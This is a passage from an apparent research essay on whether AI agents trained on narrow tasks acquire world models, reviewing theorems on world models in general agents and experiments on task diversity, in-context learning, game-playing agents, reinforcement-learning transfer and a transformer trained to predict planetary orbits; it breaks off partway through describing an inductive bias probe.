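The bound of 0.707 guarantees nothing, since any guess between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the true probability here. But even an agent that may fall up to 90% short of the best must have a fairly accurate model if it stays within that limit at a depth of 1,001. Rare events are an exception. For a transition with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the bound for a perfect agent at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so the agent need not have learned that the transition can happen.

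The guaranteed accuracy improves smoothly with depth, with no threshold at which a model becomes necessary. This gives only weak support to the view that the difference is one of degree, because the bound limits the error in a competent agent's model without describing how the agent acquired it. A network that acquired an exact model in one sudden step would satisfy the bound as well as one that improved gradually.

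They can draw more support from the proof, which uses only about n either-or goals for each transition rather than every goal up to depth n. These goals are very similar to one another. Richens and colleagues conclude that some sets of simple tasks require enough knowledge of an environment to handle, in principle, any task in it. This agrees with Yudkowsky's suggestion that a task can be narrow and still hard enough to produce something general. Richens and colleagues also apply their conclusion to evolution. An animal that had to solve such tasks at the first attempt, because failure would kill it, would need a world model even if its surroundings were not unusually varied or social. This argument has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's example of human evolution, since it would apply to many species.

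Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents had learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 with goals of depth up to 10 to 0.031 with depths up to 200, and then stopped falling. For agents trained on 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because they had little accurate knowledge to recover. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the theorem's bound useless, but the procedure still worked on average. All of these agents had learned an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model but gives no evidence about agents built without one.

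### Goals that end at the next step

No such guarantee exists for an agent that pursues only immediate goals, meaning results that must follow directly from its first action. It can be perfect at all of them without knowing any of the probabilities, because it only needs to know which action is most likely to produce each result. If pushing opens a door more often than pulling, the agent should push, whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%.

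The proof considers environments in which every action has the same effect. All choices are then equally good, so the same behaviour would be optimal whether a given transition had a probability of 0, 1 or anything in between. An observer who sees only the behaviour therefore can't learn anything about that probability. The agent may still have a world model, but its success isn't evidence that it does.

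This supports the second step of the narrow-training argument, that heuristics are enough for narrow tasks. But it applies to short goals rather than few or similar ones. The agent in the proof can handle every possible immediate goal and still needs no world model. If the theorem is a guide, training on many one-step tasks gives less reason to expect a world model than training on a modest number of long ones.

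The result for deeper goals counts against the view that heuristics alone could support long-range competence, at least if the heuristics contain no information about how the environment works. It is less of a problem for people who believe in a difference in kind, because they can accept that a broadly competent agent must have a world model but deny that narrow training ever produces such an agent. The result also doesn't support Ruthenis's view that general competence requires one particular mechanism, since the theorem shows only that the agent must have certain information, not how it stores or uses it.

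### Changes to the environment

So far the agent has faced new goals in a fixed environment. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what it must know to cope when the environment changes. They describe an environment by a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and by the probabilities of each variable's values given the values of its direct causes. The agent makes one decision, and its payoff depends on that decision and the variables. Its regret is how far its average payoff falls short of the best possible average.

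Someone then changes the environment from outside, for example by fixing the value of a variable, and tells the agent what has changed but gives it no practice afterwards. If the agent has zero regret under every such change, and under every random mixture of them, its choices determine the whole causal diagram and its probabilities for all the variables that affect the payoff. If it has a small regret, its choices determine an approximation, which may miss some weak causal links and has an error roughly proportional to the regret. There are a few finely tuned exceptions. For instance, a variable that makes the payoff more erratic without changing its average has no effect on the agent's choices, so nobody could learn about it from them.

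An example with two variables shows the idea of the proof. A market trader decides each morning whether to bring ice cream or umbrellas. We know how much profit each choice would make, depending on whether the square is wet and whether it is crowded. Past records show that the square tends to be crowded when it is dry, but we can't tell from them alone which causes which. We want to find out by watching only what the trader brings.

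Suppose the council puts up a canopy that keeps the square dry. Ice cream then earns 3 more than umbrellas if there is a crowd and 1 less if there isn't, because unsold ice cream melts. If c is the probability of a crowd under the canopy, ice cream has an average advantage of 3c − (1 − c) = 4c − 1. The trader's choice shows only whether this advantage is positive. To measure its size, we announce that the canopy will go up with probability q, and that otherwise the council will turn on sprinklers and bring in a crowd, in which case umbrellas earn 2 more. The two choices are equally good when q(4c − 1) = 2(1 − q). If a perfect trader switches from umbrellas to ice cream at q = 0.5, then c must be 0.75.

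The same method gives the probability of a crowd when the sprinklers are on. If that differs from 0.75, wetness affects crowds. We then have the council force the square to be full or empty, and find that the chance of a wet square is the same in both cases. So the arrow runs from wetness to crowds. Richens and Everitt used this kind of procedure to recover causal diagrams from simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated tasks with two hidden yes-or-no variables.

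They also prove a converse, that an agent with the right causal diagram can work out good decisions for any payoff that depends on the same variables, without further data. This would explain how training on one objective could lead to competence at others. But the diagram has to be learnable from the training data, and passive records usually fit several diagrams. No matter how large it is, a network trained only on such records can't be reliable under every change unless a further assumption picks out the right diagram.

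That is a better argument for the limits of narrow training than one based on what gradient descent rewards, because it applies to every possible learner. But as before, broader data could remove the limit, here by including interventions.

Predicting counts as a decision in this setting, so the result extends to something like the planet predictor, provided its quantities take a finite number of values. To stay accurate after any change described to it, such as a heavier Sun or a sideways push on the planet, the predictor would need an approximate causal model, though it would need much less to be accurate only on undisturbed orbits. Richens and colleagues also show that coping with changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. An agent can plan perfectly for every goal in a fixed environment using only the transition probabilities, but these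 generally don't determine which of two variables causes the other when both change within a single step.

### A model in the behaviour and a model in use

An agent may not use the model that an observer can extract from its behaviour. Suppose Alice extends her lists of turns until they cover every pair of addresses in town. Someone with all her lists could draw a good map of the town. Alice has never drawn one, and when a bridge closes she doesn't know how else to go, although her lists contain enough information to work out another route.

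Richens and colleagues prove that a world model exists in the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, but they do not claim that the agent uses it to plan. The title of the conference version, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), could suggest a stronger result. Saying that agents "contain" world models is closer to what the theorem establishes, though even that is too strong on some definitions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires a single internal simulator that supports perception, imagining alternatives and choosing actions, so Alice's lists would not qualify.

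Limits to storage are a good reason to expect very general agents to use their models. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) notes that the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n. A table with an entry for each goal would soon outgrow any computer, so no real agent could achieve them all the way Alice does. It would have to work out its answers from something more compact. But the theorem doesn't mention storage limits, and the argument doesn't apply to the goals in the proof itself, which are few enough to fit in a table.

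Conversely, the procedure may miss an accurate model if the agent plans badly with it, because the agent then violates the assumption of bounded failure. A probe of the agent's internal activity might still find the model. To learn whether an agent uses its model, researchers have to look inside it, as some did when they located plans in networks.

Some work building on the theorem overlooks this distinction. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites it as establishing that general-purpose agents need world models, argues that world modelling is missing from current agents, and trains language models to simulate the environments that agents work in. That may well be useful, but the theorem gives no reason to think developers must supply the model separately. If it is right, an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire an implicit one as it became generally competent. Richens and colleagues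 nevertheless think their result favours explicit models, arguing that developers can't avoid the problem of learning a model, so they might as well tackle it directly.

### Failure, randomness and hidden states

The assumptions are strong. If an agent fails completely at even one goal within the required depth, then δ = 1 and the bound allows any error. Real agents often fail completely at some goals. The experiment with 20 states suggests that good average performance may be enough in practice, but nobody has proved this in general, and the agents in that experiment planned with explicit models.

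Cifuentes removed the requirement that the agent choose without randomness, as long as δ is below one half. Some such limit is needed because an agent could toss a coin to decide which of the robot's arms to raise. The two results cover every possibility, so it would succeed half the time whatever the value of k. It would never fall more than 50% short of the best agent, and its choice would reveal nothing about the door. When δ is below one half, the error still shrinks roughly as 1/√n, though the guarantee is weaker. For a transition with probability one half, a depth of 101 and δ = 0.25, the error bound is about 0.14 for an agent that may randomise and 0.08 for one that may not.

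Cifuentes also showed that an agent can be much less general and still contain a model. The formal version of "at most five times in ten" has to list every acceptable order of successes and failures, and the robot's two alternatives together contain 2^10 = 1,024 such sequences. A version of the proof, however, works with only two alternatives per goal.

A third extension covers environments that the agent sees only in part, which include most real ones. If two hidden mechanisms would produce the same observations whatever the agent did, its behaviour can't show which of them is at work. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that see only their own history of observations and actions, with no label to identify the environment they are in. Any information such an agent has about its particular environment must be in its memory. A network whose weights no longer change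 therefore builds part of its world model while it runs, which is closer to what planning in an unfamiliar domain would require.

### Outside the agent's environment

None of these results addresses whether an agent trained on ordinary tasks could model the motion of the planets. By generalising to new tasks, Richens and colleagues mean pursuing new goals in an environment with the same states and transition probabilities. A household robot that met their conditions would have an accurate model of the house, but the theorem does not establish whether it could model an orbit.

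The causal theorem covers only changes to variables that are already in the environment. Richens and Everitt note that their framework doesn't naturally represent adding new variables. A spacecraft's engine is a new variable for a network that has seen only planets. Their proof also doesn't cover decisions that affect the payoff by changing the environment, as an engine burn does by changing the spacecraft's path, although they expect the result to extend to such decisions.

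Treating the house and the solar system as a single environment, with goals in both, would not solve this problem. An agent that could achieve all of these goals would have to contain a model of orbits as well as of the house. But to apply the theorem, we would have to assume that the agent was competent at spaceflight, which is the point in dispute. If an agent trained only in the house turned out to be competent at spaceflight, we could infer that its behaviour contained a model of orbits, but we would not know whether it had built that model from its concepts of cause and resource.

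## Experiments that vary how broad the training is

The theorems do not settle whether training on ordinary tasks can produce competence at remote ones. Experimenters can get closer to an answer by training the same kind of network on narrower and wider sets of tasks, then testing it on tasks that were not in its training. If the narrow-training argument is right, a network should behave as if its training tasks were the only ones, as long as that is enough to do well on them.

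### Regression with a limited number of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues tested this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). They used a problem simple enough that they could calculate what a network would predict if it had memorised its training tasks and what it would predict if it had learned a general method.

A task in their experiment is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The network sees up to 16 examples, each consisting of eight random inputs, x, and a target, y. The target is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by the corresponding number in w, plus some random noise. To predict the target for the next x, the network must work out w from the examples, which is called in-context learning.

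Before training, the researchers drew M hidden lists from a normal distribution (the bell curve) and used only those in training. Every training sequence had fresh inputs and noise, so no sequence repeated, but the sequences covered only M tasks, one per list. The researchers then tested the network on new lists from the same distribution.

They compared the network with two reference predictors. The memorising predictor, which they call dMMSE, assumes that the M training tasks are the only possible ones. It measures how well each training list w⁽ⁱ⁾ fits the examples and takes a weighted average:

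ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢw⁽ⁱ⁾, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. No predictor does better on the training tasks. The general predictor is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits w to the examples while pulling it slightly towards zero:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Each row of X is one input, y contains the targets, and I is the identity matrix. The training tasks don't appear in this formula, and no predictor does better on average over tasks drawn from the normal distribution.

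An example with a single hidden number, w, shows how much the two predictors can differ. Suppose the only training tasks were w = 1 and w = 3, the noise has variance 0.25, and the network is given a new task with w = 2.5. The examples are x = 1, y = 2.4 and x = 2, y = 5.1. Under the memorising predictor, w = 3 is about a billion times more likely than w = 1, so its estimate of w is 3. Ridge regression gives (1 × 2.4 + 2 × 5.1) / (1 + 4 + 0.25) = 2.4. For x = 4, where the true answer is 10, the memorising predictor gives 12 and ridge regression gives 9.6.

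With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer performed like the memorising predictor, very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, its performance moved towards that of ridge regression, and with 32,768 the two did about equally well on new tasks.

To locate a threshold, the researchers kept the number of tasks fixed, trained on more sequences per task, and checked how the predictions changed. With up to 16,384 tasks, the extra training made the network more specialised. With 32,768 or more, it brought the network closer to ridge regression, even on the training tasks. The second result is surprising because one would expect more training on the same tasks always to make the network more specialised.

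This counts against the claim that training produces heuristics wherever they are enough. The memorising predictor had the lowest achievable loss at every M, yet above the threshold the network learned a method that also worked on other tasks, even though matching the memorising predictor would have lowered its loss. The transformer also outperformed a smoothed memorising predictor, whose smoothing Raventós and colleagues chose to give the best results on new tasks, so it wasn't simply blending the tasks it had memorised. The training tasks didn't cover the space of possible tasks either. When the hidden lists grew from 8 numbers to 16 and then 32, the threshold only doubled each time, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially.

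Raventós and colleagues call the test tasks "fundamentally new", which seems too strong. Each task is a new list of numbers, but it comes from the same distribution as the training lists and requires the same formula. The equivalent for planets would be a network that, after training on many planets, works out the orbit of an unfamiliar one from a few sightings. The original planet predictor couldn't do that, but the task still doesn't involve engines.

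### A sharp transition or a gradual competition

For a given amount of training, performance passed smoothly from one predictor to the other as M increased. Raventós and colleagues extrapolated the sharp transition they describe from the effect of further training, which pushed the network towards memorising below the threshold and towards ridge regression above it. The crossover should therefore steepen with more training and become infinitely steep in the limit. The researchers also considered whether networks above the threshold hadn't trained for long enough to memorise. Training a smaller transformer four times as long didn't move its threshold, so they concluded that underfitting couldn't be the whole explanation.

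Later researchers have paid more attention to what happens during training. With an intermediate number of tasks, a transformer first behaves like ridge regression, then specialises in its training tasks. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, explain this as a changing trade-off between simplicity and fit. The general solution is simpler, but the specialised one fits the training tasks better, and this comes to outweigh simplicity as training goes on.

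*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) turned a similar idea into a formula that treats the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors. The weights depend on how well each predictor explains the data so far and how complex it is. The formula has three adjustable constants, and it predicted transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training on three kinds of task, without using the networks' internals. On this account, the network's behaviour changes because the weighting shifts, and that shift can be gradual.

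Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, worked out how much data each solution needs. Their documents are random strings of words, and each document has one of D topics, which determines how often each of K words appears. A network can predict the next word of any document by counting. It gives each word the probability (C + 1)/(t + K), where C is the number of times the word has appeared among the first t. If K is 32, a word that has appeared 9 times in the first 68 gets a probability of 10/100. A network that has stored the D topics can do better on documents about those topics, because it only has to identify the document's topic.

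The counting rule belongs to a family of rules with about K² adjustable values, however many topics there are. Storing the topics takes D(K − 1) values, and estimating them imperfectly adds an average excess loss of about D(K − 1)/(2NT), where N is the number of training documents and T is their length. With many topics, the network therefore has enough data to learn to count long before it has enough to store the topics. Transformers followed these predictions closely, even though Cagnetta and Christensen fitted no constants. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) derives a similar pattern for another simplified model, in which the error on new tasks rises during training if there are few training tasks and falls steadily if there are many.

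If this is right, broad training only postpones specialisation. Cagnetta and Christensen hold that any sufficiently flexible and well-trained network must end up relying on the stored topics, given unlimited data and training. That is hard to reconcile with the networks above Raventós and colleagues' threshold, which moved away from memorising as their training data increased. The two findings could both be true if real networks lack the capacity to store everything they would need to memorise.

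Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found signs of such a limit. They trained small transformers on sequences of ten symbols generated by Markov chains, in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the one before it, and varied the number of chains in training. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network learned to recognise which chain it was seeing and used stored probabilities. With more, it first learned a general method of finding earlier occurrences of the current symbol and checking what followed them. It later switched to memorised chains, but the switch took longer as the number of chains grew, and the researchers estimate that above about 7,000 it would never happen. They suggest that the network can't store that many.

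The threshold of 94 has a different cause. Both methods begin to form at the same time, and whichever predicts better early on receives more of the training signal, leaving less for the other. When Gibson and colleagues made the network learn the general method more slowly, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by telling the network which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose about tenfold. They also trained 64 networks on the same chains, close to the threshold and with different random starting weights. Some soon learned the general method, and others still hadn't by the end of training. So the outcome can depend on the starting weights as well as breadth, and a curve that averages over many runs could look gradual even if each run ended up with one method or the other.

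Gibson and colleagues also showed that the two methods use different circuits, or sets of connections inside the network. They cut connections one at a time to see which affected the predictions. In the memorising circuit, they found an internal summary of which chain the network had recognised. When they replaced one chain's summary with a second chain's, the network used the second chain's probabilities.

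Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, obtained similar behaviour from a learner that can't form new circuits, so what looks like a difference in kind may not be one. The learner, a kernel machine, predicts by comparing a new input with its training inputs, using a fixed similarity formula. Trained on the regression problem, it learned the memorising predictor gradually, starting with the simplest terms. Once it had learned the terms up to degree three (products of at most three input values), its predictions were close to those of ridge regression. As it learned the remaining terms, its predictions shifted towards the training tasks. Turnbull and Simon conclude that the general solution here is "really just underfitting the memorizing solution".

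The higher terms depend on finer statistical details of the set of training tasks. Turnbull and Simon removed some of these details without changing the number of tasks, and transformers then took much longer to memorise. They argue that the outcome depends on how closely the training tasks resemble a normal distribution, rather than on how many there are. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) also compares the two kinds of learner and finds that training on more tasks improves both on unseen tasks. The kernel learner becomes less accurate on its training tasks as a result, whereas the learner that forms its own features mainly improves.

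A kernel machine can therefore generalise to new tasks without a new mechanism, although a transformer can use one to do so. We can't conclude that a network has a new mechanism just because it solves new tasks once its training is broad enough.

### How far the new tasks are from the old ones

In these experiments the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, left a whole region of tasks out of training. Each hidden list held ten numbers whose squares summed to one, so the possible tasks formed the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. The training tasks came only from a cap around one pole. If the cap extended less than about 120° from the pole, the transformer did well on tasks inside it and worse on tasks outside. With wider caps it did about equally well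 everywhere, including near the opposite pole.

An ideal statistician who believed that tasks outside the cap were impossible would never do this, because their best answer for an outside task would be the nearest task inside the cap. But the result is less striking than it sounds, because in ten dimensions most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a cap of 120° covers about 94% of it. It is perhaps more interesting that networks trained on a 45° cap, which covers less than 1% of the surface, already did better near the opposite pole than that ideal statistician, although far from perfectly.

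Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks, along with the width of the cap, across 480 networks. Some networks couldn't handle new tasks even inside the cap, some could handle them only inside it, and others could handle them anywhere. Training on many tasks didn't make up for a lack of variety among them.

Santoro, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (2018) that a network can be good at one kind of generalisation and bad at another. They generated visual puzzles like those in IQ tests. To choose the missing panel in each puzzle, the network had to find a relation, such as a progression, in an attribute, such as the colour or number of shapes. Their best network got just above 75% right when the test puzzles were of the same sort as the training puzzles. It also did well with attribute values between those it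 had seen and with familiar relations in new combinations. It did much worse with values outside the range it had seen, such as light objects after training on dark ones. It also did worse when it had to apply a familiar relation to a different attribute, such as a progression in size after training on progressions in number.

That last failure matters for the planetary argument because someone who understands progression in general can apply it to size as easily as to number, just as someone with a general concept of a resource could apply it to a planet's energy. These networks were small by present standards and had seen only puzzles, so the result is little evidence of what later networks can do. But it shows that a network can recombine what it has learned and still be unable to apply a relation to something new. The researchers also trained networks to name the relation and attribute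 behind each answer, which improved generalisation. When the network named the right ones, it chose the correct answer 87% of the time, compared with 32% when it named the wrong ones.

### Games with new levels and new rules

Planning requires actions, which the experiments above didn't involve. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen, 16 simple video games with randomly generated levels. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of a game and tested them on levels they hadn't seen. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did far better on those levels than on new ones. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

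In many of the games, agents trained on more levels eventually did better even on those levels. This is surprising, since having more to learn usually makes training scores worse. Cobbe and colleagues think that a wide range of levels acts as a natural curriculum, in which the skills an agent learns on one level, unlike a memorised route, help it on others.

In another experiment, the agents played the training levels in a fixed order and had to complete each one before reaching the next. In most games, they became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. When the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

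Procgen supports the idea that narrow training leads to heuristics and broad training to something more general, but it doesn't show that this more general ability is planning. Cobbe and colleagues designed the games mainly to test visual recognition and motor control, and a good set of reflexes (jump when there's a gap, move away from enemies) would work on new levels too.

DeepMind's XLand, introduced in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), is a three-dimensional world in which software generates both the terrain and the games, so the rules vary as well as the layout. Agents trained there did reasonably well on a wide range of new games, and with further training they quickly learned some that were less like those they had trained on. A later version added rules about how objects affect each other. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both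 might disappear and a purple cube might appear. Some or all of the rules could be hidden, so an agent could discover them only by trying things.

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained an agent called AdA on this version, which has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. AdA attempts each task several times, for 10 to 40 seconds per attempt, and keeps its memory when the world resets between attempts. On hand-designed tasks kept out of training, AdA tried combinations of objects, found one that worked and refined its solution without any change to its weights. This took minutes, about as long as practised human players needed.

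AdA's performance is a large advance on the Procgen results by Chollet's measure of efficiency, because AdA needs only a few minutes' practice in a new game. Planning from a description, however, would require no practice. AdA's new games are also made of the same parts as its old ones, and its training had already rewarded finding hidden rules. An XLand task with gravity and orbits would be a harder test.

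Broad training wasn't enough on its own. Networks with attention, which lets them look back at particular earlier moments, could adapt to these tasks, but a standard recurrent network, which compresses everything it has seen into a fixed-size summary, couldn't. The order of the tasks also mattered, and AdA learned much better when the training program chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for it. Design choices strongly affect what networks learn about orbits too. Anyone who claims that broader data will produce planning therefore has to specify the kind of network. The mechanism that made the difference here, looking up a stored moment, was built into the network before training began, and it is one of Shea's examples of a step that works whatever the content.

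### Learning to experiment by watching

AdA learned by acting, whereas language models learn mostly from text that people wrote. Passive records like these usually fit several causal diagrams, so the causal theorem in the previous section seems to rule out learning about causes from them. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, pointed out that a network doesn't need to learn the diagram of every system in advance if it can learn how to find the diagram of a new one.

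Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to imitate records of an expert who first intervened on the variables of a small causal system and then used what they learned to reach a goal. The agents never acted during training. When they could later act, they discovered and used causal links that had never been present in the training data, and they also extended the strategy to new sets of variables.

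In a more complicated environment with visual input, the agents needed explanations in ordinary language during training. Language models could also apply such strategies after seeing a few examples of experimentation, again with explanations.

The result removes one objection to getting causal reasoning from records, but it has two important limits. The expert had already worked out that experimenting was a good idea, so the agents didn't have to. The agents also had to be able to intervene in the new system. An agent with this strategy could learn what a spacecraft's engine does by firing it a few times, but to plan the flight before launch, it would need to get that information from a description.

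### Training on mathematics and code

Since about 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to make language models better at reasoning. The model writes out an attempt at a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The problems are often in mathematics or code, where answers are easy to check. If this training taught a general ability to reason or plan, it should help in other areas too.

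*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training on mathematics made models better at logic puzzles but often worse at writing code. Training on code improved most other skills in a model that had already been trained to follow instructions. The effects were less favourable in a base model, which hadn't had that training, partly because it kept to the rigid format of code when answering other questions and the scoring program couldn't find its answers. Lower scores caused by formatting don't necessarily mean that the model's reasoning got worse.

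*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compares reinforcement learning in six areas. Models improved considerably at mathematics, code and science when trained in other areas, but improved at logic, simulation and problems about tables mainly when the training included them. The paper's explanation is that models were already trained on a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reinforcement learning can bring out that knowledge. If so, much of the apparent transfer from one area to another comes from earlier training on both.

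Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model got better and the other got worse. Since the data were the same, these opposite results must come from differences between the models before this training. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but didn't bring a general improvement.

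They also gave the models many attempts at each problem. Usually, training on mathematics made the first attempt more likely to succeed but reduced the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a puzzle about moving boxes to their targets, both measures improved. Qwen's success rate on a single attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share it solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. This gain in planning doesn't require a new ability, because making a rare approach somewhat less rare is enough to produce it. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of solving it within 1,024. If its success rate rises to once in 1,000, that chance rises to about 64%.

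Cheng and colleagues think this is most of what the training does. They sorted Qwen's solutions to 240 questions by strategy and found that the average number of strategies in 16 attempts at a question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that hadn't appeared in any of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of these strategies could be new, but 16 attempts are too few to tell, because a strategy that the original model used 2% of the time would be missing from all 16 about 72% of the time.

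These studies don't test the narrow-training argument the way the regression experiment does, because a language model is trained very broadly, on a large part of what people have written, before the narrow reinforcement learning begins. The negative results do show that practice at reasoning in one area doesn't reliably strengthen a single planner used in all the others. This is a problem for the view that language models already have such a planner, but not for Ruthenis, who thinks they don't.

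### Jumps in scores and new mechanisms

Some of these studies count an answer as simply right or wrong, so Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to all-or-nothing scoring applies to them. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each succeeds independently with the same probability, and one mistake ruins it:

| Accuracy per step | Chance that all 20 steps are right | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
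| 0.80 | 1.2% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12.2% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 35.8% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 81.8% | 0.2 |

When accuracy per step rises from 0.90 to 0.99, a model that nearly always failed now usually succeeds. The model may only be making fewer mistakes with the same method, but someone who saw only the middle column might conclude that it had learned to plan. The same figures would also result if the model had switched to a completely different and better way of choosing steps.

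The objection doesn't apply to every jump. Raventós and colleagues measured squared error, and Gibson and colleagues measured the probability that the network gave to the next symbol, both of which give partial credit. Yet the loss in Gibson and colleagues' networks fell abruptly when the general method appeared, so the scoring can't have caused that jump.

Grokking is the best-known reply to the objection, because Nanda and colleagues found the new algorithm inside their clock-arithmetic network, the circle that replaced the memorised table. The regression experiments show the opposite order, with the general method first and the memorised one later. This is probably because the table and the circle give the same answers to the training sums, so weight decay can tip the network towards the circle, whereas in regression the memorising predictor fits the training tasks better, so longer training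 tends to favour it. Consistent with this, Raventós and colleagues found that stronger weight decay lowered the number of tasks at which their networks switched to the general method, though it also made the networks' predictions worse.

Gibson and colleagues also explained why the change is abrupt. Their general method relies on an induction head, a circuit that many transformers contain. The first part of the circuit records, for each symbol, which symbol came before it. The second part finds the symbols whose recorded predecessor matches the current symbol and reads them off. Neither part is of much use without the other, so the loss hardly changes while both are weak. But slight regularities in the data strengthen both parts at a steady rate, and once both are strong enough, each makes the other much more useful and the loss drops steeply. The researchers tested this account in a simplified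 transformer by removing the regularity that strengthens the first part. As they had predicted, that part then grew in proportion to the square of the training time instead of the training time itself.

As with the clock arithmetic, either side could cite induction heads as evidence, because small changes in the weights built a new circuit. But an induction head looks up what happened last time, and the clock arithmetic circuit adds two numbers. Neither works out the consequences of possible actions, so a planner might not form in the same way. Its parts might be nearly useless until they are all in place, as in these circuits, or each part might improve it a little.

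## Networks trained to predict planetary orbits

Orbits are a good test of what a narrowly trained network learns because astronomers have two accurate ways to predict them, and only one can easily be extended to a spacecraft firing its engines.

### Curves and forces

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. His approach predicts a planet's path by fitting an ellipse to all its past positions and continuing along it. Isaac Newton's method needs much less past data. It starts from the planet's present position and velocity, computes the Sun's pull at that point, and works out where the planet will be a moment later. Repeating this step traces out an ellipse without assuming one in advance.

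Accurate prediction doesn't even require ellipses. In the second century, Ptolemy forecast the planets' positions by adding up circular motions of different sizes and speeds. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) compares this method to an early Fourier transform, which builds complicated curves out of simple waves. Enough circles can fit almost any regular path, so a good fit is not evidence that a model uses a law of gravity.

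For a computer, two positions recorded a short time apart can stand in for the velocity. With the Sun at the origin, Newton's rule is then approximately

next = 2 × now − previous − (Δt)² × GM × now / r³

where Δt is the time step, r is the planet's present distance from the Sun and GM sets the strength of the Sun's pull. The first two terms carry the planet straight on at its present speed, and the last one bends its path towards the Sun.

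Suppose GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, and the planet has moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). Without gravity, it would next move to (1.020, 0.199). Since r = 1, the Sun pulls it back by 0.2² = 0.04, so it instead arrives at (0.980, 0.199), which is also at distance 1 from the Sun. The orbit is a circle.

If something pushes the planet forward at (1, 0), raising its speed by a tenth, neither method can predict the next recorded position, (0.980, 0.219), from past ones. Newton's rule correctly gives about (0.92, 0.43) for the position after that, because it uses only the last two positions, which already reflect the new speed. A curve fitted to the last fifty positions has 49 points on the old circle and one off it, so it continues to about (0.92, 0.39), close to the circle. The planet is now on an ellipse that takes it out to a distance of 1.53 before it returns, and the fitted curve stays wrong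 until most of the old points have dropped out of the last fifty.

In Newton's laws, the sustained push of a spacecraft's engine adds a term to the acceleration caused by the Sun's gravity, but a single fitted ellipse has no term for it.

### Ten million solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. Each training sequence lists the coordinates of the star and planets at regular intervals, which are one week in half of the sequences and six months in the rest. The network learned to predict the next entry from those before it, training on about 20 billion tokens.

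Like a language model, this network chose each output from a fixed vocabulary. The researchers divided each coordinate's range, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the Earth's average distance from the Sun), into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a word. They also tried continuous coordinates, which worked less well.

The network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems that weren't in its training data. R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Its squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the planet's last position. It could also continue orbits accurately for many steps.

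### The inductive bias probe

To find out what lay behind these predictions, Vafa and colleagues looked at how the network learned new tasks from very few examples, when its answers in new cases depend heavily on its inductive bias. Their test, the inductive bias probe, reads nothing from the network's internal activity, unlike the probes described earlier. It has six steps:

1. Choose a world model to test for. For orbits this is the state of the system, meaning its positions, velocities and masses.
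2. Invent many small tasks whose answers depend only on the state. The researchers made 100 tasks with 100 examples each, and the answers were weighted sums of the state's quantities.
3. Train a separate copy of the network a little further on each task, which is called fine-tuning.
4. Give all the copies the same new inputs and record their answers.
5. For each pair of inputs, measure how well the answer to one predicts the answer to the other across all the copies.
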